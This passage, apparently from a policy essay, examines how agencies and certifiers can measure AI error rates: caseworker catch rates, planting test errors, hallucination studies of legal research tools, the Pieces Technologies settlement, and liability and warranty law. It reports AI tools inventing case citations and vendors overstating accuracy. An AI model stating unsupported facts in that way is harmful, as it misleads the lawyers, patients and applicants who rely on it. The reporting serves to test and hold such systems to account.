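When errors are rare, checking also looks like a waste of time. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every line of a financial draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, so a full check saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The incentive to check is weaker at a benefits agency, because the caseworker spends the time checking and the applicant suffers most of the harm from a missed error.

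### Minutes per case

The time for each case depends on how many caseworkers the agency employs. Suppose each works 1,540 hours a year, and comparing the AI's results with all the documents in a file takes 15 minutes and reveals 80% of the AI's errors. If caseworkers run out of time, they approve the remaining files without checking. With an AI error rate of 2%, the results would be:

| Caseworkers | Minutes available per application | Applications fully checked | AI errors caught | Errors remaining a year |
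| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 23 | 100% | 80% | 800 |
| 20 | 9 | 62% | 49% | About 2,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 31% | 25% | About 3,000 |

A human makes every decision in every row of this table, but an agency that bought the AI to save staff time will be tempted to choose a lower row.

Real caseworkers would spread their time differently, and might do better than the table suggests by checking the riskiest part of each file first. In a test in *Counting the Bandages*, the reviewer was a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than a person. When it could look up one line of a company's accounts, it caught 32% of planted errors, about twice as many as a random choice of line would have. With three lookups it caught 48%, and with nine it caught them all. Caseworkers might also do worse than the table suggests, since research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026)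 found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when under cognitive load.

The agency could give caseworkers more time by sending them only the doubtful cases, but the number of doubtful cases is hard to predict, as Yorke's results also showed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed humans to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability. For the benefits agency, that difference would be about 19,000 applications a year.

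### A signature and a catch rate

"A human signs every refusal" is an architectural guarantee that a certifier can confirm by inspecting the system's permissions. But it would still be true if caseworkers signed refusals without reading them, so a certifier should not accept it as evidence that the refusals are correct.

"Caseworkers catch at least 44% of the AI's errors" is a statistical claim. Suppose the agency plants 200 errors and caseworkers catch 100. The lowest catch rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 44%, so the test supports the claim. A certifier can check this claim too, as long as it also gives the operating conditions: the model version, the kinds of error, how common errors are and how many minutes caseworkers have. If the agency halves that time, it needs a new test.

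Agencies often want to make a claim that falls between categorical and statistical, such as "a human meaningfully reviews every case". Nobody can certify that claim until the agency defines what would count as a failure.

A measured catch rate could also help an agency in a dispute like OQ's. The CJEU set no numerical test, but proof that caseworkers reject most of the AI's wrong recommendations is much better evidence than signatures alone that the AI does not determine the result.

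### Planting errors in live queues

The best way to settle how much protection human review provides is to plant errors routinely in ordinary work. Airports have done this for years. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she spotted it. The benefits agency could do something similar:

1. Copy closed applications, change the personal details and insert mistakes of the kind the AI makes, such as a misread income or a missing child.
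2. Mix the copies into the normal queue at random, so that caseworkers cannot tell them from real applications.
3. Block the software from sending any decision on them.
4. Tell each caseworker afterwards what she caught and missed.
5. Publish the catch rate for each kind of error, along with the caseload at the time.

At ten minutes each, 2,000 planted errors a year would take up about 330 hours of caseworkers' time. If caseworkers caught half, the agency could claim a catch rate of at least 48%. With 50 caseworkers, each would see about 40 planted errors, which is too few to rank individuals fairly. Ranking them would also encourage them to reject anything that looked slightly odd.

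Planting errors might improve the review. If 0.5% of real applications contain an AI error and the agency plants errors in another 1%, caseworkers see errors about three times as often as before, which should make them more alert. But the measured catch rate would then apply only while the agency keeps planting errors.

Making planted errors realistic is harder. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. An agency that adds an AI reviewer should therefore include plenty of omissions among the errors it plants, or its test will overstate how well the reviewer performs.

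The agency can check whether its planted errors are realistic by having independent reviewers re-decide a random sample of real applications. Comparing their decisions with the AI's recommendations and the caseworkers' decisions shows how many real errors caseworkers caught, and how often they overruled the AI when it was right. If caseworkers catch 70% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones, the planted errors are too easy to spot.

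Agencies could then run experiments on the review itself, such as randomly giving some caseworkers five minutes per application and others 15, or having some read the payslip before they see the AI's figure. If the catch rate stayed near 90% even when errors were rare and the queue was full, agencies would have good reason to rely on human review. If it fell to 20%, they would do better to have caseworkers examine fewer applications properly and to stop counting sign-off on the rest as a safeguard.

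## Who answers when a safety claim proves false?

Suppose the benefits agency tells the public that at most 1 in 1,000 of its letters misstates the law, and a later check finds 1 in 200. About 1,000 applicants a year have received a wrong letter, five times the maximum the agency stated. People who lost a benefit because of a wrong letter will want it back, and may also want compensation. Whether they get either depends mostly on what went wrong in their own case, not on the false figure. But how the law treats false figures affects what agencies and providers publish. If the law punishes wrong numbers but not vague promises or silence, providers have a reason to stop giving numbers.

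### "Hallucination-free" legal research

In 2023 and 2024, several companies made categorical claims to sell AI tools for legal research. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext wrote that its tool "does not make up facts". These tools search a legal database, then have a language model write an answer from the documents they find.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. They scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source.

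| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database. Practical Law's 17% hallucination rate is misleadingly low because the tool gave so few complete answers, and nearly half of those were hallucinated.

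LexisNexis could say that its claim covered only the links. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it named a real case decided by somebody else. Ordinary software can guarantee that a link leads to a real document, but not that the document supports the sentence next to it, which is probably what most lawyers reading the advertisement cared about.

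Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how often the tools hallucinate in everyday work, because the questions were deliberately difficult. This limitation matters to a law firm deciding how much to check, but a single hallucination is enough to disprove a claim that the tools never hallucinate.

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to its main Westlaw tool, so the first version of Stanford's study of AI legal research tools covered only Practical Law. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the study had quoted an executive's claim about the Westlaw tool without testing it. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access. The Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Practical Law, but it also gave about twice as many accurate answers.

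### Later tests

These results are now old. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that both companies have since released new products, Protégé from LexisNexis and CoCounsel from Westlaw.

The closest thing to a retest is *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which covers a different task. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often, and Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws it should have found.

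The answer key came from government lawyers, who had overlooked some laws. The researchers corrected for this only when scoring a tool that some of them had helped develop, which raised its measured accuracy from 83% to 92%. The commercial tools might also have scored higher with a correction, though probably not high enough to count as reliable.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems built for research. The best, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported claim in 8% of its answers about one body of law and 20% of its answers about another. The worst made at least one in nearly half of its answers.

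In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a July 2025 test of 200 legal research questions, four other AI products scored between 74% and 78%, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. But Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, so a vendor could avoid bad publicity and its customers would not learn its score. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public.

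So far, the people who answer for AI hallucinations in court filings are mostly those who filed them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that one public tracker had listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. Most of the earlier incidents involved consumer chatbots, but specialist tools do not remove the problem. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026).

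The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that the Lanham Act, the main federal law on false advertising, does not protect a buyer, even a business, whom a supplier misled into buying an inferior product. Magesh and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic in suggesting that customers, as well as competitors, could sue under the Act over misleading claims. A misled agency would have to rely on its contract, a fraud claim or state consumer law.

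### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI that drafts summaries of hospital patients' care. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, and at least four major Texas hospitals used its product.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced that an investigation had found Pieces Technologies' figures "likely inaccurate". The settlement, described in Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, required the company to explain more clearly how it describes its products' performance, and to tell customers how to use the products and how they could cause harm. Pieces paid no penalty, denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its reported rate was accurate.

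These terms were mild. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). But breaking such an agreement counts as proof of a violation under the *Texas Business and Commerce Code*, unless the company can rebut it.

The terms did not include a corrected rate, so hospitals still had no better figure to use. Supporting a severe hallucination rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence requires checking about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and finding no severe hallucinations. At ten minutes per summary, that would take a clinician 50,000 hours. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for this test, but a hospital should have asked who had checked them.

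The Federal Trade Commission brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which had advertised 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text. The commission said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. In both cases the authorities had a specific number to investigate. A cautious company might therefore decide it is safer to publish no number, which is a good reason for governments to require one.

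### Getting the decision changed

An applicant's main remedy against the benefits agency is to have the refusal reconsidered or to ask a tribunal or court to overturn it. She generally has to show that the decision was legally or factually wrong, or that the agency broke an important procedural rule. She does not have to show that the AI caused the mistake or that anyone was careless, and the agency's certificate and error rate are irrelevant.

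How far this helps depends on the country. Section 44 of Book X of Germany's Social Code requires an authority to withdraw an unlawful refusal even after the appeal deadline has passed, and normally to pay up to four years of missed benefits (less for some benefits). If the refusal letter stated the wrong deadline, the applicant generally has a year to appeal.

American federal law can leave people who rely on an agency's wrong advice without compensation. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), Navy staff gave a retired welder outdated information about how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. He relied on it and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that the government could not pay him money the statute did not grant. By contrast, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger in 2024 after its chatbot misinformed him about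 a discount. A US federal agency might not have to honour equally bad advice from its own chatbot.

Overturning a decision also does little about delay. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, gives the example of a system that wrongly marks a family's application as suspicious, delaying help during a review. If the agency eventually pays in full, there is no refusal to overturn, but the family may already have borrowed money to pay rent.

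### Suing the state

For losses like that, the applicant needs damages, which are much harder to get.

| Law | What she generally has to prove, besides her loss and its cause |
| --- | --- |
| France | The decision was unlawful, which courts treat as a fault in itself |
| Germany | An official negligently or deliberately breached a duty owed to her. She usually loses the claim if she carelessly failed to appeal |
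| England | The agency owed her a duty of care and broke it, or an official knowingly abused power |
| United States (federal) | An employee was negligent in a way that would make a private person liable, and no exception applies |
| EU law, if a member state breached it | The rule gave her rights, and the breach was sufficiently serious |

In England, a claimant could prove that the state was grossly incompetent and still lose. In *Rowley v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2007), a mother and her children sued over the state's handling of their child maintenance. The Court of Appeal held that the state owed them no duty of care, partly because Parliament had provided other remedies.

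If liability depends on negligence, the applicant would have to show that the people who bought, tested or monitored the AI were negligent, because an AI cannot be. Test results are useful evidence of whether they were. She could also claim under the GDPR if the agency broke the regulation's ban on fully automated decisions. She would have to prove the breach and that it harmed her. To avoid liability, the agency would have to prove that it was not responsible.

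Immunity can end the case before a court considers the merits. The US government is immune unless it has agreed to be sued. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits for many kinds of negligence, but not for policy choices or misrepresentation. An agency's decision to accept one wrong letter in 1,000 looks like a policy choice, and a complaint that the agency misstated its error rate looks like a misrepresentation claim. An applicant could therefore lose even if the published rate was badly wrong.

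A fixed duty can remove this protection. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without the test data the rules required. The Supreme Court held that the exception for policy choices does not apply when officials have no choice to make. If binding rules required the benefits agency to test every model update, and officials skipped a test, the agency could not defend the omission as a policy choice.

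### Whether a certificate or an error rate helps

A certificate is evidence that somebody examined the system, but it does not make a wrong decision lawful or prove that the agency took enough care afterwards. The certifier may not have to pay compensation. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, approved the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the CJEU ruled that such a certifier has no general duty to carry out surprise inspections, although it must act if it has evidence of a problem. National law decides whether patients get compensation, and French and German courts reached different results. Most benefits systems will have no outside certifier to sue, because under the EU AI Act their providers assess their own products.

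A published error rate can help an agency if it shows that officials tested the system and responded to what they found. It hurts the agency if later checks show a much higher rate and officials do nothing, because they can no longer say they did not know. What officials knew was also central to the later Robodebt claims. Because knowledge can count against it, a badly run agency has some reason to avoid checking, although a court may decide that a careful agency would have checked.

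Some evidence suggests that people punish frankness about risk. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors wanted to punish companies more heavily if the companies had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. This is a bigger worry for private providers than for American federal agencies, which face neither juries nor punitive damages under the Tort Claims Act.

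### The new Product Liability Directive

From this month, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the agency's own computers or over the internet. The AI provider counts as the manufacturer. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

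The new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. If the benefits agency's AI went into service before then, the 1985 directive generally still applies, and it was never clear how far that directive covered software. A later substantial modification can make the system count as a new product. The new directive also removes the €500 threshold for claims, as *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* notes, but this doesn't help people whose kind of harm is excluded.

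| Harm to an applicant | Covered? |
| --- | --- |
| The benefit she should have received | Probably not, because it is a purely economic loss |
| Discrimination, or a leak of her medical file | Not by itself, though other laws may give compensation |
| A medically certified mental illness that affects her general health | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Destruction of her personal data, if she cannot recover it free of charge | Yes, for the resulting loss |

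The most common harm from a wrongful refusal is therefore the one the directive most clearly excludes. An applicant who became seriously ill after a refusal could sue the provider, but she would have to show that the software caused the illness even though a caseworker had approved its recommendation.

The directive also says that information is not a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader was hurt, but the CJEU held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider could argue that a wrong sentence in a letter is likewise only information. It is probably better to locate the defect in the software that generated the sentence, but the courts will have to decide.

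A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, or that the law requires, and what a provider says about its product affects those expectations. Saying nothing about a known risk can also leave a provider liable. In the English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), doctors knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis C, but nobody had told the public. The judge held that patients were entitled to expect clean blood, and that it did not matter whether the blood service could have avoided the infection. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), another judge held that avoidability could matter and stressed that no medical product is absolutely safe.

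A published error rate might lower what people can expect, but it should count for less with benefits applicants, who cannot apply to another agency if they dislike the rate.

### Better than a caseworker

An agency could defend its AI by showing it makes fewer mistakes than people. In Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory*, the legal scholar Amelie Sophie Berz argues that a lower error rate does not settle what English negligence law requires. Her main example is a doctor who decides not to use a diagnostic AI that is more accurate on average.

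A court would consider how likely and how serious the harm was, how burdensome precautions would have been, and how useful the doctor's conduct was. Berz sees two difficulties. The doctor may not know whether the AI's test cases resemble her own patients, so she can't tell how often it would be wrong for them. She also has to compare the AI's judgment with her own, and most doctors don't have an error rate for their own judgment. Berz concludes that a duty to use the AI would usually require more information about how it was built and tested, and a duty to follow its advice would require some way to understand that advice. Official guidance could also help set the standard.

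The same reasoning limits the agency's defence. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 3% of eligible applicants and the AI system wrongly refuses 2%. If a cheap check of the payslips would have cut the system's rate to 1%, the agency could still have been careless to omit it.

But Berz's difficulties are smaller for a benefits agency than for a single doctor. The agency can test the AI and its caseworkers on the same random sample of applications and publish the results for each group. A court should give this comparison much more weight than a supplier's average from another city, but it would still have to ask about the precautions the agency didn't take.

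### Making the provider answer for a rate

If the law does not make the provider answer for its claimed error rate, the agency can do so by contract. The agency should write the claim into the contract itself, because many contracts exclude statements made by sales staff. Product liability does not replace such a term, since the new directive compensates only natural persons and leaves warranty claims to national law.

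A provider might give a warranty, a promise it must pay for breaking, that at most 1 in 1,000 drafted letters misstates the law. If the agency checks only a sample, the parties also have to agree who bears the risk that the sample is misleading. When lawyers check 3,000 letters from a system that just meets the limit, they will find three mistakes on average but sometimes more. To avoid penalising the provider for bad luck, the parties could agree that seven or more mistakes count as a breach.

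| True rate of wrong letters | Chance of finding a breach in 3,000 letters |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 39% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 79% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 99% |

A system with twice the promised error rate would usually go undetected. If the agency checked 12,000 letters over the year and set the trigger at 19 mistakes, it would detect that system about 87% of the time and protect an honest provider nearly as well. The checks would take about 2,000 hours of lawyers' time, and the contract should specify who pays.

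The other terms matter as much as the number:

- Independent lawyers draw the letters at random and decide what counts as a mistake.
- The warranty covers every model version, and the provider announces each update.
- The provider pays a fixed sum for each estimated wrong letter above the limit.
- Any cap on liability is high enough for a fault that affects thousands of applicants.
- The agency passes compensation on to the people affected, or the contract lets them claim it directly.

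A provider that gives a warranty will reasonably refuse to pay for mistakes caused by the agency's own instructions, so both sides need records that show where a mistake began. The provider will also charge for the risk of having to pay. A small agency may have little power to change a large provider's standard terms, but several agencies buying together could ask for the same warranty.

An agency can also learn from a provider's refusal to guarantee its advertised error rate. If the provider advertises one severe error in 100,000 but will pay only when errors exceed 1 in 500, the agency should plan for a rate closer to 1 in 500.
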